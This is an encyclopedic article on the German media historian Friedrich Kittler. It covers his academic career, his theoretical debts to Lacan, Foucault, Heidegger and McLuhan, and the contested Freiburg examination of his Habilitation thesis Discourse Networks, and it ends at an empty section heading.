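# Friedrich Kittler's career, from German literature in Freiburg to media history in Berlin

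## Posts and books, 1943 to 2011

Friedrich Kittler (1943–2011) was a German literary scholar who turned to the history of media technology and helped to found Medienwissenschaft, the German kind of media studies that grew out of the humanities. He trained in Germanistik, the study of German language and literature, and his last chair, at Humboldt University in Berlin, was for the aesthetics and history of media. In the *Introduction* to a journal issue on Kittler, Fliethmann (2011) called him the most important and controversial German media theorist of his time, though Kittler more than once rejected the label "theorist".

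German universities do not make it easy to move from literature to media history. A doctorate alone does not normally lead to a professorship. The candidate writes a second thesis, which a faculty judges with the help of written expert reports, usually three. If the thesis is accepted, the candidate receives the Habilitation, a qualification in a particular subject. Sihvonen (2025), in *Kirja*, an essay for Finnish readers, compares the work to the second dissertation that earns the rank of docent in Finland. A chair is a permanent professorship with a fixed field, usually with assistants attached. By custom, universities fill chairs from outside, so most scholars work in fixed-term posts until another university offers them one. Childs (2011) noted in *Friedrich Kittler* that Kittler qualified in modern German literary history. This made him eligible for chairs of literature, and he wrote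 about gramophones and computers while holding one.

The Germanistik of his student years relied mainly on hermeneutics, the interpretation of texts for their meaning. Scholars in that tradition ask what a poem means and how a reader comes to understand it, but Kittler asked what had to be in place before anyone could write or read the poem: a way of teaching children their letters, a state bureaucracy, the machines available for recording. Heilmann and Schröter, in *Friedrich A. Kittler* (2024), describe this as a switch from spirit to equipment. Kittler had stated the programme more rudely in the title of a volume he edited in 1980, *Austreibung des Geistes aus den Geisteswissenschaften*, roughly "driving the spirit out of the humanities". The title is a pun, since the German word for the humanities contains the word for spirit.

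### Freiburg

Kittler came from Rochlitz, a small town in Saxony that became part of East Germany after the war. His family took holidays on the Baltic coast, where the remains of the V-2 rocket works still lay about and no adult would discuss them. Times Higher Education's *Friedrich Kittler, 1943-2011* (2011) traced his later interest in military technology to that silence. In 1958 the family fled to West Germany and settled in Lahr, in the Black Forest, partly because the parents did not expect their children to get a university education in the East.

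Kittler studied German, Romance philology and philosophy at the University of Freiburg from 1963 to 1972. He completed his doctorate under Gerhard Kaiser in 1976 with a thesis on the Swiss writer Conrad Ferdinand Meyer, and in 1979 he and Kaiser published a book together on Goethe and Gottfried Keller. He also worked as an assistant in the German department, from 1976 to 1986 according to Childs and to *Friedrich Kittler*, an entry in the online arts reference work Monoskop, but Heilmann and Schröter say he began in 1980. He may have held a lesser post in the department before then, which would reconcile the two dates, but this is a guess.

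He spent part of this time in California, as a visiting professor at Berkeley in 1982 and at Stanford in 1982–83. The Freiburg faculty granted his Habilitation in 1984, after a dispute that took far more than three evaluations. He published the thesis in 1985 as a book, *Aufschreibesysteme 1800/1900*. Its English title is *Discourse Networks*, after Kittler's term for the technologies and institutions through which a culture selects, stores and processes data. He visited California a third time in 1986–87, at Santa Barbara.

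Geoffrey Winthrop-Young, a Germanist in Vancouver whom Kittler taught in Freiburg, divides Kittler's work into three phases, and Heilmann and Schröter adopt his division. Until about the mid-1980s, Kittler mostly read literary texts using discourse analysis, Michel Foucault's study of the historical rules that determine what can be said, by whom and where. The Meyer thesis, the book with Kaiser and *Discourse Networks* belong to this phase. The second phase runs to about 2000 and deals with technical media. Its main books are *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter* (1986), the essay collection *Draculas Vermächtnis* (1993) and *Optical Media*, the text of lectures from 1999. After 2000, Kittler turned to ancient Greece and planned a history of Western media starting there, titled *Music and Mathematics*.

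The phases are only a rough guide, and they match Kittler's posts poorly. *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter*, the book that made his name as a writer on machines, appeared before he held a chair. *Dichter Mutter Kind*, on German literature and the family between 1760 and 1820, came out in 1991, in the middle of the technical period. Partington (2012), in *Friedrich Adolf Kittler, 1943–2011*, quotes Winthrop-Young's other image for the career, a "widening spiral" in which Kittler kept returning to the same themes while covering a longer stretch of history.

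### Bochum

In 1987 the Ruhr University in Bochum appointed Kittler to a chair in modern German literature. The place suited him, since Bochum had, according to Monoskop, been at the forefront of the German reception of Foucault. From 1986 to 1990 he also headed a research project on literature and media analysis in Kassel, paid for by the DFG, Germany's main public funder of research.

Much of Kittler's writing from these years concerns war. In a 1988 essay he described rock music as a misuse of army equipment, arguing that the electronics of civilian entertainment had come out of military communications. His 1989 essay on Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked on breaking German ciphers, appeared in a volume he edited with Georg Christoph Tholen. In it he argued that one algorithm-driven machine can always beat another if it has all of the enemy machine's algorithms and some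 more, and that this had decided the Second World War. In 1993 he argued that the optical telegraph, a chain of signalling towers, met a military need, since the mass armies that followed the French Revolution required orders to travel faster than before.

This is lopsided as history, because Kittler hardly mentions soldiers, fuel or factories in his account of how the Allies won. Heilmann and Schröter call his choice of the war as an example a maximal provocation. It was still unusual work for a professor of German literature, and his teaching was moving in the same direction. In the summer of 1992 he announced a weekly colloquium in Bochum on literature and computer science. The following year the Centre for Art and Media in Karlsruhe gave him its Siemens Media Arts Prize, *Draculas Vermächtnis* came out with the subtitle "technical writings", and Humboldt University called him to Berlin.

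### Berlin

The new chair was for the aesthetics and history of media, in the department of cultural studies. The critic Florian Cramer, whom Monoskop quotes, points out that Kittler never held a chair in "media studies", only one in literature and later one in aesthetics. People often remember him as a professor of media studies all the same. The Berlin post gave him more freedom. In Bochum an argument about radio still had to be, at least nominally, an argument about literature, but now he could range, as Partington put it, "unapologetically across Hendrix, Homer and Heidegger".

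Markus Krajewski, a student of those years who became a media historian, describes the teaching in a memoir. Two of Kittler's classes changed every semester. Among them he mentions radio history and radio plays, the European history of universities, and a class on the history of drugs that Kittler taught with his colleague Thomas Macho and that overfilled its room. Two other classes stayed the same, one on programming and the other an advanced seminar, the Oberseminar, titled "History of Media and Science". It met on Tuesdays from six to eight, and students could attend only by personal invitation. Its guests included David Kahn, then an editor at the *New York Times*, the film-makers Harun Farocki and Andrei Ujica, and scholars from Japan and South America. One session might cover the genealogy of the popes and another what the musicologist Erich von Hornbostel did in the First World War.

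Several of Kittler's lecture courses became books. *Eine Kulturgeschichte der Kulturwissenschaft* (2000) is a cultural history of cultural studies, and *Philosophien der Literatur*, a course from 2002, was published after his death. The best known is *Optical Media*, a 1999 course that runs from linear perspective in the Renaissance to computer graphics. Kittler based his concept of a medium partly on information theory, Claude Shannon's mathematical account of how messages are coded and sent through noisy channels, and he cared most about the channel. In the lectures' plainest statement of how media change, he argued that technical innovations respond only to one another, as in an arms race, and that their enormous effect on the human senses is a by-product. He doubted the common assumption that a new medium appears because it serves a human wish, such as to see further or talk more easily.

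A 1998 essay gives the example of television. European television showed 50 pictures a second and American television 60 because engineers matched the rate to the frequency of the local electricity supply to avoid interference, not to suit viewers' eyes. Heilmann and Schröter think this idea of escalation still holds up. They apply it to quantum computers and to machine learning, which in their account became both possible and necessary because networked computers had produced so much data. They disagree with Kittler about the cause. They argue that competition between firms also drives escalation, so nobody has to accept his view that every artificial intelligence begins and ends in war. That seems right, and the television example supports their argument because it doesn't involve the military.

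This view of media lay behind his preference for the title of media historian. In 1986 he wrote that understanding media remains impossible, despite the title of Marshall McLuhan's *Understanding Media*, because the communications technologies of the day steer all understanding from a distance. A theory of media would then be a product of the media it set out to explain, whereas a historian can at least describe how a device came about and what it displaced. The same objection presumably applies to the historian's understanding, but the argument does explain why he chose the more modest title. Kittler was not keen on other people's names for his work either, and hardly used the phrase "Berlin School", his own department's term for itself. Winthrop-Young and van den Oever, in *Rethinking the Materiality of Technical Media*, introduce him as the man generally considered the father of media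 archaeology, but Heilmann and Schröter doubt that he saw that field as his own.

His students were less reluctant than he was to found a school. Monoskop lists Bernhard Siegert, Bernhard Dotzler, Cornelia Vismann, Wolfgang Ernst, Claus Pias and Krajewski among them. Outsiders called the circle the "Kittlerjugend", a pun on the Hitler Youth. Krajewski remembers the name as a jibe at the few students who programmed with Kittler, whereas Partington uses it for an entourage that joined him at conferences and added costumed performances to his papers.

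Students in the programming group wrote theses on Shannon, on the sandbox war games of the Prussian General Staff and on the history of the card index. Krajewski later published a media history of the servant. Kittler's questions apply to servants and paper slips because both store or carry messages, although neither needs electricity. German scholars use the term "cultural techniques" for such work, meaning practices such as reading, writing and counting. Matthias Bickenbach pointed out, in the same journal issue as Krajewski, that Kittler took up the term only in 2000.

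By then he was turning away from modern technology. In a late interview he said that the computer age had become too complex for people to grasp and describe properly. *Music and Mathematics* starts from the Greek alphabet, which Kittler regarded as the first to write vowels. In his account, Greek notation had brought language, numbers and music together, and digital code was now doing so again, so he could present computers as a return to Greek sources. Krajewski found *Music and Mathematics* the most personal of Kittler's books, close to autobiography in places, with carefully crafted prose rhythms and many allusions to friends.

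Kittler planned eight volumes in four parts, from the philosophers before Socrates to the Turing machine. He finished two, *Aphrodite* (2006) and *Eros* (2009), both in the first part, on Greece. Partington considered some of this late work the most baffling Kittler wrote, and reported the complaint that he had given up the radical side of his early books for cultural nostalgia and a questionable picture of Greek purity.

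He also taught from 2005 at the European Graduate School in Saas-Fee, Switzerland. Heilmann and Schröter date his retirement from Humboldt University to 2009, and Monoskop dates it to 2008. Either way, he stayed on as a guest professor of media philosophy, funded by the publisher Hubert Burda. On 15 July 2011 he spoke in public for the last time, at the institute's old building in Sophienstraße. *Friedrich A. Kittler, Professor* (Geoghegan and Kassung, 2016) describes him that afternoon as a "sixty-eight-year-old Germanist", which was still fair after eighteen years of teaching at Humboldt University. Kittler died in Berlin on 18 October. *Mythographer of Paradoxes*, a friend's essay on the farewell address, probably mistakenly gives 11 October, since the obituaries agree on the later date.

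### Reception

German academics treated Kittler as a classic early on. A 1997 introduction to media theories covered him alongside Walter Benjamin and McLuhan, giving him 39 pages, and in 2005 Winthrop-Young published an introductory book on him in a popular German series. According to Heilmann and Schröter, no other German-speaking media scholar of his generation had been the subject of such a book. They also find that his influence in Germany has declined since his death, if not earlier. Younger scholars have turned to other methods, such as actor-network theory, which follows how people and things act on one another in practice. Scholars in the neighbouring discipline of communication science, which has its own learned society in Germany, never took much notice of him, and the field's recent textbooks leave him out.

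Winthrop-Young explains in the 2011 journal issue that Kittler's first American readers came mostly from departments of English and American literature. By the 1990s, the Germanists were occupied with other subjects, such as identity, memory and the Holocaust. As a result, Americans got to know *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter* and the second half of *Discourse Networks*, but Kittler's early studies of Goethe, Schiller and Hoffmann remained largely unknown to them. British interest grew from 2006, when the journal *Theory, Culture & Society* devoted a special issue to him.

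Kittler's books have continued to appear in translation since then. The first French version of *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter* came out in 2018, according to Les presses du réel's *Friedrich Kittler*. A Korean version followed in 2019, and *Discourse Networks* was published in Japanese in 2021. *Operation Valhalla*, an English collection of 18 texts on war and media, also appeared in 2021.

Heilmann and Schröter also give a political reason for the decline at home. For some years, critics have faulted Kittler over gender, race and Eurocentrism. The evidence of Eurocentrism is clear enough, since he thought little of writing systems older than the Greek alphabet or from outside Europe and hardly wrote about them.

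The best-known defence of Kittler's ethics predates most of this criticism. In his foreword to the English *Discourse Networks* of 1990, David Wellbery argued that the book sides with the victims it describes, among them the writers Bettina von Arnim and Karoline von Günderrode and the psychiatric patient Daniel Paul Schreber, and that it has an "unmistakable compassion for the pathos of the body in pain". Winthrop-Young first calls this preposterous, given how often Kittler mocked sentimental talk about the body, and then half accepts it. He thinks Wellbery hoped that American readers, used to thinking of gender as a historical construction, would notice things in the book that Germans had missed. This partly answers the criticism on gender, but it does not address the charge of Eurocentrism, which rests largely on the Greek books Kittler wrote more than a decade later.

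Scholars will have better texts for these debates as the collected writings appear. Work on the edition began in 2012 with support from Burda's foundation, and the first volume, containing essays, articles and reviews from 1981 to 1983, came out in 2022. Busch, Dörfling and colleagues describe a team of about thirty around the Germanists Martin Stingelin and Moritz Hiller. According to Monoskop, the German Literature Archive in Marbach holds Kittler's unpublished manuscripts and letters and part of his library. The editors also plan to cover his electronics, and in 2013 they commissioned two contributors to edit the circuit diagrams of a synthesizer.

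## What Kittler took from Lacan, Foucault, Heidegger and McLuhan

Kittler worked out most of the ideas behind his media history in Freiburg, before he had written much about machines. The French writers he read there, whom critics usually call poststructuralists, had a bad reputation in German universities. One nickname for them was "Derridada and Lacancan", and Partington recalls in the *Radical Philosophy* obituary that many people associated their ideas with a discredited irrationalism. Kittler took what he could use from each of them and showed little respect for the rest.

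### Lacan and the Meyer dissertation

Kittler wrote his dissertation between 1969 and 1974, and it came out in 1977 as *Der Traum und die Rede* ("dream and speech"). It analyses what its subtitle calls Conrad Ferdinand Meyer's "communication situation", the conditions under which Meyer communicated at all. Kittler took his method partly from the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan and partly from Paul Watzlawick, a psychologist of communication, whose importance for the book Hiller (2015) points out in *Unter Aufschreibesystemen*. *Successful Paranoia* (2019) places the dissertation among Kittler's early studies of literature, madness and truth, and traces the direction of his later work back to his use of Lacan in them.

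Lacan suited a study of communication because he treated the unconscious as the discourse of the Other rather than a private store of feelings. He meant roughly that other people's language is at work in us before we speak for ourselves. As a young man, Kittler travelled to Strasbourg every two weeks to learn more. According to Monoskop, he went to lectures on Lacan, which someone retelling the story could easily turn into lectures by Lacan. If Kittler did hear Lacan in person, it was more likely during Lacan's visit to Freiburg in January 1975, when Kittler had already written his dissertation.

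Kittler's readers know Lacan best for his division of mental life into three registers. The symbolic is the order of language, where a sign is defined only by its difference from other signs. The imaginary originates in what Lacan called the mirror stage, in which a child takes its reflection for a unified self. The real is what escapes any system of signs.

Kittler paired each of Lacan's three registers with a machine. He matched the typewriter with the symbolic because it sets down letters from a fixed stock, one at a time, with spaces between them. He matched the gramophone with the real because it stores every vibration that reaches it, including noise that nobody could write down. He matched film with the imaginary because viewers see continuous movement when a projector shows them 16 or 24 still pictures a second. Weinberger (2010), in *Rausch, Halluzination und Wahnsinn*, accordingly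 describes Kittler's cinema as an "implemented" mirror stage. In this account, film also took over a function of poetry. Readers around 1800 had seen poems run like films in their heads, and in Weinberger's summary, film turned what they had taken for a dream from the depths of the soul into a simple optical trick.

The scheme is usually associated with *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter*, whose title lists the machines. But Wellbery's foreword to *Discourse Networks* already finds it in the second half of that book, which came out a year earlier. Wellbery also notes that Lacan meant the registers to hold for anyone who speaks, while Kittler made them the result of a division of labour among media. That division did not exist until about 1900, because before then writing had to do all the work that was later divided among these media.

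This is ingenious, but some of it is more convincing than the rest. The pairing of film with the imaginary rests on an actual mechanism. The typewriter is a weaker case, because printers had been setting separate letters with spaces between them for centuries. Kittler also has to argue that typists no longer shape the letters by hand or guide them by eye. Partington reports that such arguments thrilled some readers and left others "distinctly unconvinced".

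Kittler was already suspicious of psychoanalytic criticism by the time the dissertation appeared. In February and March 1977 he drafted his part of the introduction to the volume *Urszenen* ("primal scenes"). In it he rejected every attempt by literary scholars to find an origin for speech, whether psychoanalytic, hermeneutic or sociological. He still drew on Lacan, but he now read Lacan through Foucault and, as Weinberger observes, Foucault through Lacan. He treated Lacan's Other as something a historian could look up, such as a school regulation or a method of teaching the alphabet.

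### Foucault and the colloquium of 1976/77

Kittler considered Foucault the most important of the poststructuralists. Partington writes that Kittler, who had grown up under East German communism, preferred to stay in his room with Foucault and Pink Floyd while his Marxist fellow students occupied buildings. The two men never met, and the sources give different reasons. Partington repeats Kittler's regretful story that a sudden attack of nerves spoiled his best chance, while Monoskop says Foucault declined all of Kittler's invitations. Both could be true if Foucault would not come to Freiburg and Kittler lost his nerve somewhere else. The Marbach estate includes correspondence with Foucault, which may settle the question.

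The best evidence of how Kittler used Foucault comes from a colloquium in the Freiburg German department, which Hiller has reconstructed from the papers in Marbach. Gerhard Kaiser, Kittler's doctoral supervisor, opened the colloquium, "The Concept of Literature as a Problem", in October 1976 before about three dozen people. He said that a student had prompted it by complaining, at the end of her degree, that she still did not know what literature was. Four colleagues helped him, including Kittler, who had been his assistant since 21 July 1976. (Heilmann and Schröter say the assistantship began in 1980, which looks like a mistake given that date.) Heinrich Bosse and Erich Kleinschmidt began with the role of schools in the making of literature. Kittler took over in December, probably for five sessions, and was to show how the rules they had described shaped the texts themselves.

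The department was then split between Kaiser's kind of scholarship, which treated literature as a world of its own, and a Marxist group that saw it as a product of society. Kittler belonged to neither side. He later complained that the sociologists had found steam engines and looms even in Goethe, but no typewriters.

Kittler's two-page handout starts from Foucault's essay "What Is an Author?". Kittler wrote that being an author is a "contingent discursive product of certain cultures", not an empirical status. Someone wrote *Faust*, but a culture needs rules before it can treat a text as the expression of one person, and Kittler set out to find those rules. One was copyright, codified in 1794, which made a text the intellectual property of a genius. After that, a writer could break the old rules of poetics, because the continuity of a life now held the works together, as Kittler showed with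 Goethe's autobiography. Publishers brought out collected editions arranged around the author, and critics learned to find the owner's spirit in the work. The law had therefore partly created the author whom literary scholars took as their starting point.

The rest of the handout deals with what Kittler called the erasure of writing. Faust, alone in his study, translates the opening of St John's Gospel and replaces "the Word" with "the Deed". Kittler thought Faust was treating a written text as if it were speech that came from within him. Kittler took from Jacques Derrida the idea that people who hear themselves speak acquire an illusion of pure consciousness. He cautiously suggested that near-universal literacy had produced this effect on a large scale, so that writing now felt like actively hallucinating a voice and reading like passively hallucinating one.

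In the summary at the end, the soul produces discourse, poetry distributes it and philosophy consumes it. Hiller concludes that this is already the basic structure of the "1800" half of *Discourse Networks*, three years before Kittler began to write the book. Only the mothers, the civil servants and the women readers are missing. The "1900" half gets a single sentence, about a literature that nobody could translate. Kittler also tried out terms from electronics in his private notes for the colloquium, but he left them off the handout.

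The work described so far mostly applies Foucault to Goethe. In an essay of July 1986, Kittler claimed to have gone two steps further. First, he argued that a diagnosis of the present has to include how technical media store, transmit and calculate data, which discourse analysis leaves out because it works on written archives. Second, he argued that once writing had lost its monopoly, scholars could and should describe how it had functioned as one medium among others, with help from information theory. Partington quotes a slogan from the same year that summarizes the argument: "All discourse is information, but not all information is discourse." Foucault's rules were a historical a priori, or precondition, of speech, whereas Kittler looked for a technical one, as *Academic Networks 1982/2016* (Sprenger, 2016) puts it.

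### Mothers and machines

Kittler took the German title of *Discourse Networks* from the memoirs of Daniel Paul Schreber. He explained in the *Unpublished Preface to Discourse Networks* that Schreber's word stood for the question of where, in whose name and to whom people write. The book compares two answers to that question, a century apart.

The example for 1800 is a change in how children learned to read. They had previously learned the names of the letters and recited them one by one. Reformers such as the Bavarian school official Heinrich Stephani had mothers teach them the sounds instead. According to the notes on *Discourse Networks, 1800*, Stephani's 1807 primer was for mothers who wanted "the pleasure of speedily teaching their children to read". Mothers had to practise a pronunciation free of dialect so that their voices could serve as a standard. Lovink (1989) stresses that the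 state had an interest in this because the mothers were raising its future officials.

Kittler thought the method changed what reading was. A child who has learned letters as sounds in a loved voice still hears a voice when reading silently, and takes it to come from within. Poets then wrote as though translating the speech of Nature, whom they imagined as a mother, and their readers felt addressed by a soul. Philosophers explained what the poetry meant. Wellbery concludes that, on this account, hermeneutics is a skill Europeans acquired by training eyes, ears and vocal organs together, not something people have always done with texts.

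It also explains why Kittler no longer trusted psychoanalytic readings of the Romantics. A critic who finds that a Romantic poem is ultimately about the mother only repeats what the Romantics said themselves. In an essay collected in *The Truth of the Technological World*, Kittler described how the mother replaced both the nurse and the dominant father at the centre of a new, smaller family. He therefore treated Freud's family drama as a record of this recent kind of family.

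Goethe was in his late fifties when Stephani's primer appeared, so he cannot have learned to read from it. Kittler can reply that Stephani belonged to a movement that had begun in the late eighteenth century, but the argument still fits the readers of Romantic literature better than its older authors.

For 1900, Kittler turned to machines and experiments that record language without regard to its meaning. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his own memory by counting how many times he had to read a series of nonsense syllables to learn it by heart. He used nonsense because meaning would have distorted the measurement. The phonograph also ignores meaning, recording a cough in the same way as a sentence. In lecture notes from December 1984, which Hiller cites, Kittler called the mother the "source of discourse" in 1800 and wrote that technical media had taken her place in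 the later network.

Around 1800 only books could store a sequence of events in time, so readers had to supply the sounds and images themselves. Literature lost this privilege once machines could store sounds and images. Writers were left with letters on a page, and the best of them made that their subject. Stéphane Mallarmé insisted that poets make poems out of words, not ideas. At the end of *The Order of Things* (1966), Foucault speculated that "man", as the central figure of modern knowledge, might soon disappear. On Kittler's account of this change, as Wellbery notes, "man" had already disappeared in the thirty or so years around 1900.

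### Heidegger, mostly unnamed

Martin Heidegger was still a presence in Freiburg when Kittler studied there, and an awkward one because of his support for National Socialism. Kittler read him early but hardly mentioned him in print before the 1990s. He was more open in his notes for the colloquium, which begin with the question of what it means to speak. He admits there that he has "stolen" the answer from Heidegger.

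Kittler's borrowing from Heidegger depends on the German verb *heißen*, which can mean "to mean" or "to be called", but also "to bid" someone do something. Heidegger had used this ambiguity in *Was heißt Denken?* to turn the question of what thinking means into the question of what bids us think. Kittler did the same with speaking and answered "Es heißt uns sprechen", roughly "it bids us speak". But he changed what "it" referred to. For Kittler, it was a set of rules that make people speak and that hold in one period and not in another. The colloquium was about finding these rules.

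In an interview published in 2006 and quoted by Monoskop, Kittler said that Foucault and Lacan had mattered in Germany because they offered ways of "returning to Heidegger without naming him". The notes of 1976 partly support this, since they show that he knew at the time that he was doing so. But the remark oversimplifies his own work. The handout's argument about copyright and authorship comes from Foucault and would stand without Heidegger. Kittler had not always avoided the name, either. During a Freiburg demonstration against the Vietnam War in 1968, he carried a sign reading "Being and Time", the title of Heidegger's main work. In the interview excerpted in Aphelis's *friedrich kittlers protest sign*, he agreed that he had meant the sign to distance himself from the protest.

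Heidegger also contributed to Kittler's account of the typewriter. He objected that the machine takes language away from the hand, which he thought set human beings apart. Wellbery points out that Kittler kept this observation but dropped the regret. Kittler also gave the observation a history through Nietzsche, who was half blind and an early owner of a typewriter. He connected the machine with Nietzsche's idea of morality as something stamped into the body.

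### McLuhan and the extensions of man

Kittler learned from the Canadian literary scholar Marshall McLuhan to look at the medium before the message. Heilmann and Schröter call McLuhan Kittler's model and see his influence in Kittler's slogans, such as "There is no software". But Kittler disagreed with McLuhan's description of media as extensions of man, which puts human beings at the centre and treats media as equipment added to them.

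Kittler did not reject this at once. In the preface he wrote for his thesis in 1983 and revised in 1987, he still called literature an "extension or replacement of the central nervous system", as Sprenger points out. "Replacement" already departs sharply from McLuhan, but the phrase still defines literature by its relation to the body.

In *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter* (1986), Kittler wrote that "all that remains of people is what media can store and communicate". He also reworked the book's opening. Hiller found a typescript that begins "I am attempting a description of the situation". Above this, Kittler pencilled a new version in which "the media that carry us" deserve a description. The printed book drops the "I" and opens with the claim that media determine our situation.

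In an essay on the history of communication media, Kittler finally dismissed McLuhan's formula: "Media are not pseudopods for extending the human body." A pseudopod is the temporary arm that an amoeba pushes out to move or feed. Kittler went on to say that media follow a logic of escalation that leaves us behind. Heilmann and Schröter found a similar idea in the communication scholar Klaus Merten, who wrote in 1994 that the more media there are, the faster new ones appear.

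The idea of escalation is hard to reconcile with *Discourse Networks*. Wellbery praised Kittler for treating the arrival of technical media around 1900 as a contingent event, with no plan or direction behind it, but an escalation has a direction even if nobody planned it.

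## How the Habilitation was examined, 1982 to 1984

Kittler began writing *Discourse Networks* in December 1979 and submitted it to the philosophical faculties in Freiburg in the summer of 1982. The typescript was 581 pages long and had no introduction. The word *Aufschreibesysteme* appeared only in the title, and Kittler did not state his method or say how his work related to other people's. The faculties took two years to accept it as a Habilitation thesis.

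The case became a legend in German media studies. Hiller complains that historians of the field keep retelling the same story about it and say almost nothing about how Kittler came to write the book. Readers could not check the legend until 2012, when Ute Holl and Claus Pias published the evaluations, which together are as long as a small book, in the German media studies journal *Zeitschrift für Medienwissenschaft*.

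### Eleven evaluations

The committee began, as was usual, with three reviewers from among its members. Gerhard Kaiser wrote first and supported the thesis. As Kittler's doctoral supervisor and employer he was hardly neutral, and he had contributed to the volume on driving the spirit out of the humanities. Gerhard Neumann, also a Germanist, supported the thesis too. Both had doubts, particularly about how brusquely Kittler presented his ideas, but they thought the provocation deserved an answer. The third reviewer, the Romance philologist Hans-Martin Gauger, rejected the thesis.

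Kittler left for Stanford at the end of September 1982, when only Kaiser's evaluation had been submitted, and had to follow the rest by post. On 17 December the committee decided to ask him for a statement of his method. Its members could not agree on a compromise, so they also called in more reviewers. Five came from within the discipline, and four of them judged the thesis favourably. Of the three from other disciplines, one supported it and two had reservations.

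That makes eleven evaluations, the number Sprenger gives. Some accounts give thirteen, which may include the committee's final report and Gauger's written dissent.

In the end every member of the committee except Gauger voted to accept the thesis. In their report, they described the case as a decision about "the validity of an atypical piece of scholarship" and, without dismissing the criticism, argued that the discipline needed such disruptive work. They also admitted that they found it difficult to judge Kittler, because most of them practised hermeneutics and he regarded it as a counterpart to poetry, not as a way of explaining it.

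Gauger feared that the decision would set a precedent and damage the standing of German literary studies. The Freiburg historian Gottfried Schramm, also very critical of the thesis, noticed that the risk ran in both directions. He wrote that later scholars would judge the faculty by the Habilitation it had approved.

### Objections and replies

Gauger's complaint about method was the easiest to verify. Kittler had not justified his approach or explained his main concepts, and Gauger thought the omission was deliberate. In July 1983 Kittler replied by sending the committee a preface that explained the title and how his approach went beyond those of Foucault and Derrida.

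He also told the committee that by describing who wrote, who read and who interpreted in a given period, literary scholars could make statements about more texts than a study of one author or genre covers, without appealing to the spirit of the age. Sociologists of literature, he argued, could replace broad words such as "society" with named institutions and their tasks. The philosopher Manfred Frank, one of the later reviewers, called the preface "an impressive methodological synthesis". Other reviewers did not share Frank's understanding of the method, although Kittler had stated it in July 1983.

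Kittler's technical vocabulary remained a problem. Wolfram Mauser, a professor of German literature in Freiburg since 1964, parodied it in his evaluation. He accused Kittler of mixing alternating and direct current in his circuits, wondered why there was never a short circuit, and suggested that perhaps no current was flowing at all. The joke has a serious point, because an engineer can find out why a real circuit fails. Kittler insisted in the preface that he used terms from electrical and control engineering as precisely as possible and not as metaphors. He valued them because they belonged neither to philosophy nor to psychoanalysis, and because they allowed him to take a system of communication apart step by step, as if from its blueprint. These reasons do not answer Mauser, because Kittler had no way to measure what passed from mothers to poets as an engineer can measure the feedback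 in an amplifier.

Kaiser, the conservative supervisor, was more receptive to this language than Mauser. In his evaluation, he wrote of "cultural-technical control loops". Sprenger points out that Kittler and others later adopted the term "cultural techniques", so Kaiser was using a similar term well before his former student.

The objections to Kittler's history have held up better. Mauser wrote that from section to section he found a contradiction between the evidence and Kittler's interpretation of it, and that he could not call this contradiction productive. Schramm accused Kittler of reading meanings into texts instead of out of them. Others complained that he ignored continuities, chose examples to suit his argument, and distorted those examples. Claudia Liebrand, who wrote about the evaluations in 2014, similarly observed that Kittler's style is to draw the largest possible conclusions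 from very few references.

Two reviewers saw the same material more favourably. The philosopher Rainer Marten praised Kittler's "historical-inductive method", meaning that Kittler worked upwards from documents. Neumann thought Kittler's account of how techniques of reproduction reveal a culture's patterns was "breathtakingly accurate". Both were judging the approach as a whole, so a reader can agree with them and still think that Kittler got particular texts wrong.

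Sprenger considers many of the critics' observations well argued and still valid. He refers readers to the evaluations for the historical details that contradict Kittler, because Kittler's preface deals only with method and theory. But he also asks whether it might be better to overlook such errors in a project of this size. That seems too generous. Kittler based his picture of 1800 on a few primers, school regulations and scenes from literature, so a mistake about one of them matters more than it would in a survey of hundreds of sources.

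Gauger went further than the historical critics and denied that Kittler was arguing at all. He called much of the thesis "an irrational discourse" and later wrote that Kittler was simply putting on a show, not trying to prove anything by observation and argument. Schramm felt like a man of the world who had strayed into a séance where an inspired speaker was announcing his illuminations.

Manfred Schneider, a Germanist who had recently moved from Freiburg to Bochum, rebutted Gauger's evaluation in fifty points. He called it a parody of the rational discussion it was meant to defend. On truth, he appealed to Foucault and to Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, whose work was still new to most German academics in 1983. He argued that Kittler relied on the evidence he presented and did not pretend to pursue truth, and that evidence is an effect of persuasion that depends on the conventions of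 a given discourse.

Schneider's reply is lively but risky. If evidence persuades only according to conventions, the conventions of a Freiburg committee count too, and under those Kittler had failed to persuade Gauger. Schneider also spent more effort evaluating Gauger than evaluating Kittler. Marten's defence helped Kittler more, because it treated his use of documents as an ordinary kind of argument.

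Kaiser himself raised the most awkward problem. According to Kittler, hermeneutics was part of the delusion it claimed to interpret. If so, the reviewers' standards were products of the system he was describing, and the reviewers could not legitimately use them to pass or fail him. But Kittler was asking these reviewers for a qualification and expected them to follow his interpretations of *Faust* and Hoffmann, so he needed at least some of the skills he had called delusional. Kaiser warned that this came close to a performative self-contradiction, in which the act of presenting a thesis conflicts with its claims. He also found Kittler's view of scholarship shockingly pessimistic.

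He nevertheless treated the difficulty as a reason to accept the thesis. He wrote that candidates seldom treated the university with so much derision, but that Kittler was shaking it up to keep it from growing complacent. Neumann took the more literary view that the text was itself a kind of recording system and so demonstrated the problem it described. Both men left the contradiction unresolved but argued that a faculty could learn from it, and the committee's majority evidently agreed.

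In "Post-Hermeneutic Criticism," his foreword to the English edition of Kittler's book, David Wellbery presented this same break with hermeneutic standards to American readers as the book's strength. He began with Georg Simmel's remark that changes of fashion, unlike those of history, have no substance. The remark was apt because some of the Freiburg evaluators had called the thesis fashionable.

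### French theory in Freiburg

The reviewers were also arguing about French theory in general. Kaiser supported Kittler but worried about the esoteric habits of the disciples of Lacan and Foucault. The department had been through something similar in 1977 with Klaus Theweleit's dissertation *Male Fantasies*, a study of the violent imagination of German paramilitaries after the First World War that drew on Deleuze and Guattari. Although its professors were wary of French theory, the department produced both *Male Fantasies* and *Discourse Networks*, which Monoskop counts among the first influential large-scale German engagements with it.

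Kittler later blamed the trouble partly on hostility to France. In an interview quoted by Sprenger, he said he had looked up one of the first three reviewers afterwards. The man had found him pleasant to talk to but had felt obliged to reject the thesis, for fear of producing another Michel Foucault. The reviewer was presumably Gauger, since the other two had supported Kittler.

Dislike of France is a rather weak explanation for the whole case. Gauger was a scholar of Romance languages and is unlikely to have disliked France. His written objections concern Kittler's concepts, style and use of argument, and a philologist could have raised them against a German author. There is no reason to doubt that Foucault's name made matters worse, but most of the evaluations still favoured Kittler.

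### The preface

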